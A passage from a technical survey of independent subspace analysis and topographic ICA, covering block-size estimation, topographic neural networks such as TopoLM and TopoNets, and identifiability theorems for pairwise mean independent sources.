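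### When the entropy condition fails

A uniform density over an equilateral triangle violates the condition for every choice of axes. Projecting it onto a line gives a density with a single peak and straight sides, whose entropy is ½ + log(L/2), where L is the length of the projection. For a triangle with sides of length 1, L is smallest, about 0.87, along the three heights and largest, 1, parallel to the sides. The entropy is therefore lowest along the heights, whose directions are 60 degrees apart. At least one of these directions is not an axis, and for that direction the condition would require both axes to have the lowest entropy too. This is impossible because the axes are perpendicular and no two of the heights are.

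The theorem gives no guarantee for such blocks, but it does not predict failure either, because its condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues say that how widely the two-step method applies is an open question, and report that many algorithms use it successfully. In *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2012) still describe the general claim as a conjecture.

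The result can also depend on the ICA algorithm. Theis mixed one irreducible two-dimensional block with a single source and ran JADE, Extended Infomax and FastICA 100 times. None recovered the original mixing matrix, as expected, because the data do not determine the axes of the block. Theis reports that JADE and Extended Infomax still found the correct subspaces, but does not report this for FastICA.

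In *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2006) tested the method on blocks that the theorem was not known to cover. They used 50 two-dimensional blocks, each spread evenly over the shape of an English or Greek letter. After running FastICA, they had to sort 100 outputs into 50 pairs, which can be done in about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary grouping and swaps two outputs from different blocks whenever this lowers the dependence between blocks. It measures dependence by applying cos(u) and cos(2u) to every output and adding up the squared covariances between blocks. Both functions have the same value at u and −u, so they detect sources whose magnitudes are related, as in energy correlation. In all the simulations, the swaps stopped after two to six passes through the data's coordinates.

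Szabó and Lőrincz measure the error with a version of the Amari index for M blocks. Multiply the estimated separating matrix by the true mixing matrix, divide the product into blocks, and let gᵢⱼ be the sum of the absolute values in block (i, j). The index is

r = [Σᵢ(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ / maxⱼ gᵢⱼ − 1) + Σⱼ(Σᵢ gᵢⱼ / maxᵢ gᵢⱼ − 1)] / [2M(M − 1)].

The index is 0 if every estimated block matches one true block and 1 in the worst case. If every unwanted block in the product is 1% as large as the matching one, the index is 0.01.

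With 30,000 samples, the average error for the letters was 0.58%. For three spherical blocks, which do satisfy the entropy condition, the error rose from 1.40% with 20 dimensions per block to 3.19% with 100. The letter results suggest that the method also works in cases the theorem doesn't cover. However, the sources in a letter depend strongly on each other, the data had no added noise, and the algorithm knew that every block had two dimensions.

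Even when the two-step method finds the right blocks, it may not make the best use of the data. Lahat's error analysis of covariance-based methods supports using the correct groups from the start. However, Szabó and colleagues note that in earlier computer studies, algorithms that search for whole blocks sometimes did worse than ICA with grouping. The findings are compatible because a search over whole blocks can lose its theoretical advantage through poor entropy estimates or local optima.

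### Joint block diagonalization

Another approach looks for the blocks in a set of matrices. Theis (2005), in *Blind signal separation into groups of dependent signals using joint block diagonalization*, proposed it for separating dependent groups, and his 2006 paper extended it to unknown block sizes. For whitened data x and any n × n matrix M, define

C(M) = E[(xᵀMx)xxᵀ] − M − Mᵀ − tr(M)I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted terms are what Gaussian data would give, so each entry of C(M) is a weighted sum of fourth-order cumulants. Cumulants that involve two independent blocks are zero. In the coordinates of the true sources, every C(M) is therefore block diagonal, with nonzero entries only inside the blocks.

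Choosing different M's gives a set of matrices C₁, …, C_K. The algorithm looks for one orthogonal matrix E that makes all of them as block diagonal as possible, by minimizing

f(E) = Σₖ ‖EᵀCₖE − blockdiag(EᵀCₖE)‖².

Here blockdiag keeps the entries inside the blocks and sets the others to zero, so f is the sum of all squared entries outside the blocks. With finite data, no E makes f exactly zero.

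Theis runs ordinary joint diagonalization, the method behind JADE, rather than minimizing f directly. This method rotates two coordinates at a time to make every off-diagonal entry small. He then reorders the columns of E so that the remaining large entries form blocks. The dependence inside a block should prevent the algorithm from removing those entries completely.

To support this shortcut, Theis argues that an exact block solution is a local minimum of the ordinary diagonalization objective if the coordinates inside each block are chosen as well as possible. Take two coordinates from different blocks, with diagonal entries a and b in one of the matrices. Rotating them into each other by a small angle with sine ε changes the sum of the squared diagonal entries by

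−2(a − b)²(ε² − ε⁴).

The rotation therefore never increases the diagonal or shrinks the off-diagonal entries. In the ε² term, Theis's printed formula has a² + b² where it should have (a − b)². This hides the case where a equals b in every matrix, when the rotation changes nothing and the method has no information to use. Theis also considers only one pair of coordinates at a time in his proof, which does not by itself rule out an improvement from several rotations together. He notes that the objective may have other minima.

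An orthogonal E cannot correct whitening errors, so some researchers do not require E to be orthogonal. *Algorithms for Nonorthogonal Approximate Joint Block-Diagonalization*, by Tichavsky and Koldovsky, presents three algorithms without this requirement. Two of them replace the rotation of two coordinates with a more general matrix operation.

### Finding the block sizes

If the block sizes are unknown, the goal is to find the largest number of blocks for which f is zero. On real data, this rule would always return a single block, because estimation errors leave small nonzero entries everywhere. Theis therefore averages the diagonalized matrices, treats entries below a threshold as zero and reorders the coordinates to gather the remaining entries along the diagonal.

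In a test on 100 noisy artificial matrices, each 40 × 40, the algorithm recovered ten blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Separating actual sources was harder. Theis mixed a uniform source with three two-dimensional blocks and one three-dimensional block, shaped like letters and solid figures, and drew 10,000 samples. With a threshold of 0.015, the algorithm split one of the two-dimensional blocks into two single sources. Theis could rejoin them only because he knew the true sizes, and he describes the method as quite sensitive to the threshold.

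He also tested how the method handles Gaussian sources, combining two of them with a uniform source and a two-dimensional block. With 100,000 samples, the method separated the Gaussian part almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs and failed in the other. The median kurtoses of the first two outputs were close to zero, as they should be for Gaussian sources.

In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) find the block sizes by linking the outputs of ICA. They apply cos(u) and cos(2u) to the outputs, compute the correlation between each pair under each function, and add the two absolute values so that opposite signs cannot cancel. Two outputs are linked if the sum exceeds a threshold, and each connected group becomes a block. The procedure is fast, with the number of steps growing at most as the square of the number of outputs, but a single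 false link between two blocks merges them.

With 20,000 samples, the average error was 0.5% for six blocks shaped like solid figures and 0.75% for ten letters or ten cartoon faces. These errors are for well-chosen thresholds, which Szabó and Lőrincz identified using the true mixing matrix, which an analyst with real data does not have. They also measured how precisely the threshold had to be set by dividing the largest threshold that gave the best result by the smallest. This ratio was 4.45 for the solid figures, 5.09 for the cartoons and 2.05 for the letters, and it grew with the number of samples.

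Póczos and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by treating the outputs as points in a network. The strength of each connection is the estimated mutual information between two outputs, and a standard clustering algorithm cuts the network where the connections are weak. In a simulation with ten blocks of two to five dimensions each, 30 dimensions in total, the estimated blocks closely matched the true ones, but the researchers published only a diagram of the result, without an error figure. They also applied the method to 4,800 computer-generated images of faces with six expressions, asking for four subspaces. These corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the facial profile and the eyes. The grouping looks sensible, but the researchers chose the number of subspaces themselves, and there is no known correct answer.

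All three ways of finding group sizes rely on limited signs of dependence, and all would miss the dependence among the two coins and their product. Any two of these sources are independent, so the mutual information and the correlation of cosines are zero for each pair. The fourth-order cross-cumulants are also zero, and Theis's method would return three single sources. The dependence first appears in a third-order statistic, the average of the product of all three sources, which is 1 instead of 0. Póczos and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise measures can fail this way but find that they work well in many practical cases. Estimating the entropy of whole groups would detect the dependence, but it requires much more computation and is hard to set up when the group sizes are unknown.

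## Networks trained to group or order their units, 2010 to 2026

Estimating block sizes from data is difficult. Researchers who built these models into neural networks mostly avoided the problem by fixing the groups or the grid in advance and training the filters to fit. The first such networks, from 2010 to 2012, learned features from unlabeled images and video. Later networks represented transformations or imitated the maps found in the brain.

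### Pooling different filters

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, then pools neighbouring outputs into one number. The pooled value changes little when the image shifts. It has no similar tolerance for rotation or changes of size, because each pool contains only shifted copies of one filter.

In 2010, Le, Ngiam and colleagues, in *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, relaxed this rule by requiring only filters k steps apart to be identical. With k = 1 the network is an ordinary convolutional one, and with a larger k each pool can combine different filters. Pooling unit i computes

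pᵢ = √( Σ_{j∈N(i)} (wⱼᵀx)² ),

where N(i) is a block of 3 × 3 neighbouring filters. Training minimizes the sum of all pᵢ over unlabelled images and keeps filters that see the same patch perpendicular. Apart from restricting each filter to 8 × 8 pixels, this is the topographic likelihood with G(y) = −√y.

The researchers learned filters from the 24,300 training examples of NORB, a set of stereo photographs of objects in five categories, and then trained a linear classifier on the pooled outputs. The classifier reached 94.5% accuracy, and 96.1% after they also adjusted the filters using the labels. The best earlier convolutional network had reached 94.4%. The researchers also examined which images activated the pooling units most and found that some units tolerated changes in scale and rotation.

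The accuracy did not depend on this tolerance. The network that scored 94.5% had k = 1, so it was an ordinary convolutional network with an unusual training objective. The comparison between values of k is uneven, because only networks with k = 1 ran fast enough to use 48 sets of filters. Le and colleagues also trained the same k = 1 network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy was 51.5% with filters from ordinary ICA and 58.7% with filters trained with the pooled objective. Every pool held copies of a single filter, so this gain came from making the pooled outputs sparse and not from a learned arrangement of different filters.

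### Subspaces for video

A year later, *Learning hierarchical invariant spatio-temporal features for action recognition with independent subspace analysis*, by Le, Zou and colleagues, replaced the overlapping neighbourhoods with separate groups, as in ISA, but kept the same pooling formula. The inputs were video blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and ten frames, with 200,000 blocks sampled from each of four data sets. ISA is slow on large inputs, so the researchers trained one layer on small blocks, applied it at overlapping positions in a larger block, and trained a second ISA layer on the combined outputs.

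The pooled units of the first layer responded to moving edges and were selective for an edge's orientation, spatial frequency and speed, but tolerated changes in its position. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing human actions, the features reached a mean average precision of 53.3%, compared with 47.7% for the best hand-designed features in the same pipeline and 50.9% for the best published result. On a set of YouTube videos, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.8%.

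*Action Recognition Using Hierarchical Independent Subspace Analysis* (2015) cites a method that later beat these records, reaching 64.3% and 85.4% on the same two data sets. The method is based on the paths of points tracked through a video.

### Ten million video frames

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), at Stanford and Google, trained the largest network of this kind in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. It had one billion parameters and trained for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had three stages, each of which filtered its input, pooled the results over overlapping 5 × 5 neighbourhoods with the same square root of summed squares, and normalized local contrast.

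Each of the three stages minimized

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √( ε + Σᵢ h(i,j)(W₁ᵀx)ᵢ² ),

summed over the training examples. W₁ holds the filters, W₂ turns their outputs back into an input, and h gives the fixed pooling weights. The first term replaces the requirement that filters be perpendicular, which a network with more filters than input dimensions cannot satisfy. The second term is the topographic penalty.

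Le and colleagues tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. The best unit distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74.0% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The face unit's response was robust to shifts, changes of scale and rotation of the head in depth, although this test used only ten faces for each kind of change. Removing the contrast normalization lowered the accuracy to 78.5%, but the researchers published no version without pooling, so the contribution of the topographic penalty is unknown.

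They then trained the network to recognize about 22,000 categories of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with the previous best of 9.3%. The same network reached 13.6% without unsupervised training, so learning from unlabelled images accounted for about a third of the improvement.

From 2012 onward, convolutional networks trained directly on labelled images dominated object recognition. *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) suggests that unsupervised learning had not improved results because many unsupervised methods are designed to preserve as much information about the input as possible, whereas a classifier has to discard everything irrelevant to its task.

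### Shared variances in an autoencoder

The networks described so far used the topographic objective to find filters for a classifier. Keller and Welling (2021), in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*, returned to a full probability model with hidden variances. They built it into a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder estimates hidden variables from an input and a decoder reconstructs the input from them.

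In their model, the hidden variable at position i is

Tᵢ = (Zᵢ − μ) / √( Σ_{j∈N(i)} Uⱼ² ),

where all the Z's and U's are independent standard Gaussian variables and μ is a learned offset. Neighbouring positions share some U's. If the sum under the root falls from 4 to 1, the standard deviation of Tᵢ doubles from 0.5 to 1, and any neighbour with the same U's becomes more variable too. With μ = 0, these are the sources of topographic ICA for φ(y) = 1/√y and squared Gaussian variance variables.

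The decoder is a neural network, so the mixing no longer has to be linear. For each image, the encoder estimates a mean and a spread for every Z and U. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes estimates that differ from standard Gaussians. Like the 2001 approximation, this maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood, but it keeps all the shared terms under the root, most of which the earlier method dropped.

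Keller and Welling first placed the variables on a torus with 5 × 5 neighbourhoods and trained the model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They judged the resulting map by eye and found that units that responded to similar digits, slants and stroke widths were near one another.

To represent transformations, they divided the variables into separate rings, which they call capsules, and trained on short sequences in which an object moved, turned or changed size. The U's now also connect successive images, with a shift of one place per step, so a U that influences position 5 for one image influences position 6 for the next. The likelihood is therefore higher when a pattern of activity moves around the ring as the object changes. After training, one can generate images that the encoder did not receive by encoding part of a sequence, shifting the activity around the rings and decoding the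 result.

The table gives results for dSprites, a set of simple shapes. The correlations are between the distance that activity moves around the rings and the actual change in the image. The error measures the difference between the shifted activity and the activity the encoder computes for the later image.

| Model | Correlation, horizontal position | Correlation, orientation | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
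| Shifted sharing across the whole sequence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 344 |
| Shifted sharing across two thirds of it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,034 |
| Shifted sharing across one third of it | 0.67 | 0.52 | 2,549 |
| Sharing across two thirds, without a shift | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1,951 |
| Sharing between neighbours only | 0.17 | 0.09 | 2,971 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.18 | 0.11 | 6,934 |

Shared variances alone produce a map, but moving along it does not correspond to transforming the image. That correspondence appears only when training links movement along the map to the order of the images. Keller and Welling also gave each ring as many positions as a sequence had steps, so they supplied much of the structure themselves. They warn that the correspondence is approximate and has no formal guarantee.

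### Smoothness losses in language and vision models

Other researchers kept the usual training task and added a penalty for differences between neighbouring units. *Beyond topography* (2025) traces this idea to a small network from 1992, in which Jacobs and Jordan penalized long connections. It also describes later losses that compare either the activations or the weights of nearby units.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, compared activations. They trained a language model similar to GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and assigned the 784 units of each layer to random positions on a 28 × 28 grid. For a batch of text, they computed the correlation between the activations of each pair of units and collected these values in a vector r. A second vector d held the inverse distances between the same pairs. The spatial loss is

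½(1 − corr(r, d)),

computed within small neighbourhoods, multiplied by 2.5 and added to the usual loss for predicting the next token.

For example, three units in a row might have distances of 1 between neighbours and 2 between the ends. If both neighbouring pairs have a correlation of 0.6 and the end pair has 0.1, the loss is zero. If the first neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.1 and the other two pairs have 0.6, the loss is 0.75. Dividing every correlation by ten changes neither result, because the loss depends on the pattern of the correlations, not their size.

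The researchers measured clustering with Moran's I, calculated from how strongly each unit preferred verbs to nouns. Moran's I is near 0 when preferences are scattered at random and near 1 when neighbouring units have very similar ones. It was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in a control model without the spatial loss. Blurring the activations to imitate a brain scanner raised the values to 0.81 and 0.60. Blurring makes any map smoother, so the unblurred values are the better comparison.

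The spatial loss made TopoLM modestly worse on two of three measures. TopoLM scored 0.71 on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, while the control scored 0.76. Its prediction loss on new text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the control, so it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average. TopoLM did slightly better on GLUE, a set of language tasks for which the models were trained further, scoring 0.68 against the control's 0.65.

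*Topoformer* (2025) describes a different method, which restricts connections to nearby units. The method produced maps in a BERT-style language model "without significantly compromising task performance". When Rathi and colleagues tested an earlier version, Moran's I for verbs and nouns was 0.66, higher than in TopoLM, but only about 11% of units had a statistically significant preference. A map can therefore be smooth without clear clusters for the property being tested.

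In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) placed each unit's incoming weights at one point of a grid, blurred the grid by shrinking and then enlarging it, and rewarded a high cosine similarity between the original and the blurred grid. They measured smoothness as the difference between the highest and lowest correlations between units across all distances on the grid. In an image classifier, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3%, compared with 6% for an earlier topographic method that reached similar smoothness. At the strongest TopoNets setting, accuracy fell by 25%. Language models trained with the same method stayed at or near their baselines on BLiMP.

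### Rewarding what topographic ICA rules out

These losses reward linear correlation between neighbours, not energy correlation. TopoLM's loss is the same for two units that share only their variance as for two independent units. The TopoNets loss affects correlation indirectly, through the weights. If a layer's inputs are white, the correlation between the outputs w₁ᵀx and w₂ᵀx equals the cosine similarity of their weights. The TopoNets loss raises this similarity for neighbours, whereas topographic ICA keeps it at zero. In this respect, both language models are closer to correlated topographic analysis than to topographic ICA.

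Deb and colleagues found that smoother networks had a lower effective dimensionality, defined as (Σλ)²/Σλ² for the eigenvalues λ of the activations' covariance matrix. For two units of equal variance with correlation c, this equals 2/(1 + c²), which falls from 2 to 1.6 as c rises from 0 to 0.5. A loss that rewards only energy correlation could leave the dimensionality at 2.

### Trained maps and ordinary networks

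All these experiments support the claim that training can give a network groups or maps with tolerable drawbacks. They do not test whether networks trained in the ordinary way already contain families of dependent features. For example, the units in TopoLM's control had random grid positions that played no part in training, so clustering on the grid would be low even if some units depended strongly on one another. Testing for such families requires measuring dependence between the features themselves.

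It is also unclear whether an imposed map makes a network easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained image classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring units' weights. Unlike a cosine loss, this penalty also falls if all the weights shrink. With the strongest penalty, accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 59.6%, and individual units were no more selective for particular categories than without it.

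The researchers did find that the most active units affected the output more, relative to random units, in the network with a map than in the ordinary network. For each category, they took the 16 most active units, copied their activations from an image of that category into the processing of another image, and measured the change in the category's score. In the network with a map, the change was 2.79 times as large as for 16 random units, compared with 1.68 times in the ordinary network. They interpret this as evidence that the map concentrates computation in local clusters.

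The link to the map is weak, however. The 16 units were chosen by activity, not position, and were only about 6% closer together than in the ordinary network. With a weaker penalty, the ratio still rose to 2.27 although the units were not significantly closer. The statistical support is also less secure than it looks, because the reported p < 0.0001 comes from treating 20 categories in three networks as 60 separate cases. Comparing the averages of the three networks gives p = 0.082.

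### No map for SAE latents yet

Ranka and colleagues also fitted ordinary SAEs, with no grid, to their networks. They report that the topographic penalty reduced the average number of active latents from 1,274 to 1,134. But they also state that the SAE allows only 32 active latents at a time, so either the description or the count must be wrong, and the reduction is hard to interpret.

As of October 2026, no published SAE for network activations appears to place its latents on a grid and penalize them by neighbourhood, although a small or differently named study may exist. Such an SAE could use the topographic penalty that the 2012 image network combined with reconstruction. With one latent per pool and ε = 0, that penalty becomes the sum of absolute values used in many early SAEs. Larger pools would favour placing latents that are active together next to one another, although, as in topographic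 ICA, some neighbours might be similar only in sparseness.

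## Recovering single sources without independence, 2022 to 2025

Fixing groups or a map in advance lets a network learn dependent features, but does not guarantee that it learns the true directions. Even for linear mixtures, Kawanabe and Müller still lacked a proof in 2005 that the data determine variance-dependent sources. Mesters and Zwiernik gave a proof for several such models in 2022, and by 2025 researchers knew much more precisely how far one can relax independence and still recover single sources.

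### Which rotations preserve a pattern of zeros

Whitening determines the sources s only up to an orthogonal matrix Q, so every candidate for them has the form y = Qs. Independence would make all off-diagonal cumulants of s zero at every order. Mesters and Zwiernik require only certain entries of the cumulant tensor to be zero, at a single order r, and ask which matrices Q keep those entries at zero. At best, the only such matrices are signed permutations, which reorder the sources and can change their signs. For five sources, there are 2⁵ × 5! = 3,840 of these.

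Take two sources with third cumulants a and b, and suppose that both third-order cross-cumulants, κ₁₁₂ and κ₁₂₂, are zero. Rotating the pair by an angle θ changes the cross-cumulants to

cos θ sin θ (b sin θ − a cos θ) and cos θ sin θ (a sin θ + b cos θ).

The squares of the two brackets add up to a² + b², so both brackets can be zero only if a and b are both zero. If at least one source has a nonzero third cumulant, the zeros remain only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees.

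The first theorem extends this to any number of sources and any order r above two. If the cumulant tensor of order r is diagonal, with at most one zero on the diagonal, only signed permutations keep it diagonal. The proof writes the tensor as the polynomial Σᵢ Tᵢxᵢʳ, where Tᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry. A rotation that mixed sources j and k and kept the tensor diagonal would require

Tⱼxⱼ^(r−2) = Tₖxₖ^(r−2)

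for all values of xⱼ and xₖ. When r is three or more, this forces both entries to be zero. When r is two, the variables drop out and the condition is only that Tⱼ equals Tₖ. Whitened sources all have a variance of one, so they always meet it, which is why covariance cannot identify the rotation.

The theorem makes no assumption about cumulants of other orders, so the sources can be strongly dependent. It applies to variance-dependent sources whose underlying signals are skewed, because the average of sᵢsⱼsₖ is the average product of the three activity levels times the average product of the three signals, and the second factor is zero unless i = j = k.

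### Symmetric sources

If the sources have symmetric distributions, their third cumulants are all zero and the first theorem gives no result at that order. The fourth-order tensor is not diagonal, because κ₁₁₂₂, the energy correlation before scaling, is nonzero. Mesters and Zwiernik therefore let an entry be nonzero only if every index in it appears an even number of times. At order four, κ₁₁₁₁ and κ₁₁₂₂ may be nonzero, while κ₁₁₁₂ and κ₁₁₂₃ must be zero.

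This pattern leaves only signed permutations if the sum of source j's fourth cumulant and its cross-cumulants κⱼⱼᵢᵢ with all other sources i is different for each j. Suppose three sources each have a fourth cumulant of 3, and the cross-cumulants are 0.5 for sources 1 and 2, 1 for sources 1 and 3, and 1.5 for sources 2 and 3. The sums are 4.5, 5 and 5.5, so the pattern identifies the three sources even though their fourth cumulants are equal.

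The proof relies on this kind of tensor staying the same when one source changes sign. If a rotated set of axes also has the pattern, flipping any of the new axes must leave the tensor unchanged. When the sums differ, this is possible only if the new axis coincides with an old one. But if exchanging two sources leaves the tensor unchanged, their sum and difference also fit the pattern, as in Hyvärinen and Shimizu's method of matching fourth moments.

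The second theorem covers topographic and other variance-dependent sources if the sums differ. It also covers mean independent sources, for which knowing all the others does not change the expected value of any one. Economists often have reasons to assume mean independence. In a market, for example, a demand shock should not predict the average supply shock, although both may vary more in turbulent times.

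### A simulation with unexpectedly low errors

Mesters and Zwiernik tested estimators based on these patterns by simulating two sources that shared a random variance factor. They drew 1,000 data sets of 200 points each for every type of underlying signal. The table gives the average Amari error, which here runs from 0 for perfect separation to 1. Topographic ICA received the true variance structure, which the other methods did not use.

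| Method | Gaussian | Student's t | Skewed | Two separate peaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Third-order zeros | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Fourth-order zeros | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Topographic ICA | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| FastICA | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| JADE | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The fourth-order method beats both ICA methods in every column. Signals with two separate peaks have very low kurtosis, so methods that favour heavy tails tend towards the halfway directions. This explains topographic ICA's error of 0.91.

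The Gaussian column casts doubt on the size of the advantage. Two Gaussian signals with a common variance factor form a spherical pair, so no method can find their axes. A random angle gives an average error of about 0.44, the same as FastICA and JADE. The fourth-order method scores 0.30, and information in the data cannot explain the difference. The other columns have a related problem. Both signals in a pair had the same distribution, so the two sums in the second theorem are equal, and a rotation by 45 degrees fits the zeros as well as the true sources do. An estimator with no further information should often pick the wrong one. The low errors suggest that the search started near the true solution or was helped in some other way.

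### Sources that are independent only across groups

Cardoso's block model does not fix the coordinates inside a block. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies the same grouping but allows extra assumptions about the sources within each group. In this model, called partitioned ICA, the groups are mutually independent, so every cumulant that involves sources from different groups is zero.

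Rotating the sources within a group preserves these zeros, and so does exchanging groups of equal size. Garrote-López and Stephenson prove that, for general cumulants of one order, no other orthogonal matrix Q preserves them, assuming that each submatrix of Q corresponding to a pair of groups is zero or has full rank. Theis's uniqueness theorem for irreducible blocks doesn't need this assumption because it uses the whole distribution rather than cumulants of one order.

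An example with four sources in two pairs shows why using cumulants of a single order can fail. Rotating each pair by 45 degrees makes its third-order cumulants diagonal. At this order, the pairs therefore look like four separate sources, and one can group one rotated component from each pair. The matrix that does this has blocks of rank one, which the assumption excludes. An analyst cannot check the assumption directly, because it concerns how the estimate relates to the unknown true sources.

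The more useful result for recovering single sources combines groups with the even-index pattern. If the fourth-order cumulants within each group have this pattern and the sums differ from source to source, then under the same rank assumption the only remaining ambiguity is a signed permutation, so the data also determine the axes inside the groups. A group of sources with unequal energy correlations can meet this condition. In a spherical group, all sources have the same fourth cumulant and the same cross-cumulants, so the sums are equal and the data do not determine the axes.

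### Pairwise mean independence

In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) looked for the weakest assumption of this kind that still identifies the sources. Their answer is pairwise mean independence, which requires that E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ] for every pair of different sources. Knowing one source then does not change the expected value of any other source, but it may change other properties of that source's distribution, such as its variance.

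Independence implies mean independence, which implies pairwise mean independence, which implies zero correlation. None of these implications can be reversed. Two fair coins and their product are pairwise mean independent but not mean independent, since the first two determine the third. A standard Gaussian variable z and its square are uncorrelated but not pairwise mean independent, because z determines z². Mean independence can also hold in only one direction. Knowing z² leaves the expected value of z at zero, since both signs are equally likely.

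If zero-mean sources are pairwise mean independent, every cumulant in which i appears once and j fills all the other places, such as κ₁₂₂₂ at order four, is zero. This is because the average of sᵢsⱼᵏ is the average of sⱼᵏ times the conditional mean of sᵢ given sⱼ, which is zero. Ribot and colleagues also prove the converse under a standard condition on the tails of the distribution: sources with this pattern of zero cumulants at every order are pairwise mean independent.

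For five sources, independence sets 65 of the 70 distinct fourth-order cumulants to zero, while pairwise mean independence sets only 20. These 20 conditions still outnumber the ten unknown angles of the rotation, but this count alone does not show that the solution is unique.

If the direction of source j turns slightly towards source i, the kurtosis along it changes at a rate of 4κᵢⱼⱼⱼ. When this entry is zero, the kurtosis at source j is stationary, meaning its rate of change is zero, for turns towards source i. Pairwise mean independence therefore requires n perpendicular directions at which the kurtosis is stationary for every turn. Most fourth-order tensors have no such set. In two dimensions, for example, kurtosis has a maximum and a minimum as the angle changes, but they need not be 90 degrees apart.

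### The theorem and its limit

Mesters and Zwiernik had conjectured that a general tensor with this pattern keeps the pattern only under signed permutations, and proved it for two sources. Ribot and colleagues proved the conjecture for any number of sources in a companion paper and used it to prove their main theorem. By this theorem, if A is square and invertible, and the sources are sufficiently general and pairwise mean independent, then the data determine A up to the order and scaling of its columns, as in Comon's theorem.

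"Sufficiently general" means that a certain polynomial in the cumulants of some order is not zero, which excludes only special combinations of values. The theorem also applies to any family of models between independence and pairwise mean independence, if the cumulants of the particular sources are sufficiently general.

Topographic and variance-dependent sources belong to this range. Knowing one source may show that another's activity level is probably high, but it gives no information about the underlying signal, so the other's expected value remains zero. The same applies to sources arranged on a tree, where each source is the product of independent zero-mean factors along the path from the root. Two sources that share a branch have related magnitudes but unrelated signs.

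A further theorem shows that if sᵢ is mean independent of sⱼ for all pairs except one, general sources are no longer identifiable from their cumulant tensor at any single order above two. With two sources, only one of the two axes then has to be a direction where the cumulant is stationary. The maximum and the minimum both qualify, and because they are generally not perpendicular, they give two different sets of axes.

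This result concerns general sources, and particular ones can still be identifiable. Ribot and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian source s₁ and a second source s₂ = (s₁² − 1)/√2. The pair is not pairwise mean independent, because s₁ determines s₂. Its fourth-order cumulants still have the required zeros, and the fourth cumulants of the two sources are 0 and 12, so the fourth-order tensor identifies the mixing matrix.

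### Which sources are general enough

In ordinary ICA, it is enough that at most one source is Gaussian. Pairwise mean independence needs more. Ribot and colleagues give two criteria that an analyst can check on low-order cumulants:

- At order three, at most one source may have a third cumulant of zero.
- At order four, the fourth cumulants of the sources must all be distinct.

Either criterion is meant to be sufficient on its own. For two sources, the first follows from the third-order calculation above. To derive the second, let k₁ and k₂ be the fourth cumulants and m the cross-cumulant κ₁₁₂₂. Rotating the pair by θ turns the two entries that must be zero into

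cos θ sin θ [k₂ sin²θ − k₁ cos²θ + 3m cos 2θ]

cos θ sin θ [k₂ cos²θ − k₁ sin²θ − 3m cos 2θ].

The two brackets add up to k₂ − k₁, so they cannot both be zero if the fourth cumulants differ. In that case, only multiples of 90 degrees preserve the pattern. If both fourth cumulants equal k, the first bracket becomes (3m − k) cos 2θ and the second is its negative. Both are then zero at 45 degrees for any m, but they are zero at every angle only if m = k/3.

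The last case is a spherical block. Every spherical vector is pairwise mean independent, because the expected value of one coordinate given another is zero by symmetry. In a spherical pair, the cross-cumulant is always one third of the fourth cumulant, so the pattern holds for every choice of axes. A spherical block therefore satisfies pairwise mean independence but is not sufficiently general for the new theorem, and an analyst can still recover only its subspace, which is consistent with the block ambiguity of ISA.

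Equal fourth cumulants without this special ratio leave just one alternative for two sources. Suppose that two independent sources both have a fourth cumulant of 3, so m is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, both fourth cumulants and the cross-cumulant are 1.5. Both pairs fit the pattern. Higher-order cumulants don't help if the sources are symmetric and identically distributed, because their normalized sum and difference are also pairwise mean independent. Ribot and colleagues illustrate this with a uniform distribution on a square, which remains pairwise mean independent when the square is turned onto a corner. Comon's theorem would identify the sides of the square as the axes, since only they give independent sources, but pairwise mean independence allows both orientations.

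This exception matters for topographic ICA because sources on a ring meet neither criterion if they all have the same symmetric distribution. Their third cumulants are then zero and their fourth cumulants are equal. An algorithm can still find their axes by using more than the zeros, such as the peaks of kurtosis when the underlying signals are Gaussian.

### Three sources that meet the criterion but remain ambiguous

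Ribot and colleagues state both criteria for any number of sources and describe them as necessary and sufficient. Their proof reduces larger problems to pairs of sources, but this omits cumulants that involve three sources. Pairwise mean independence allows κ₁₂₃ to be nonzero, and the third-order criterion fails for certain values.

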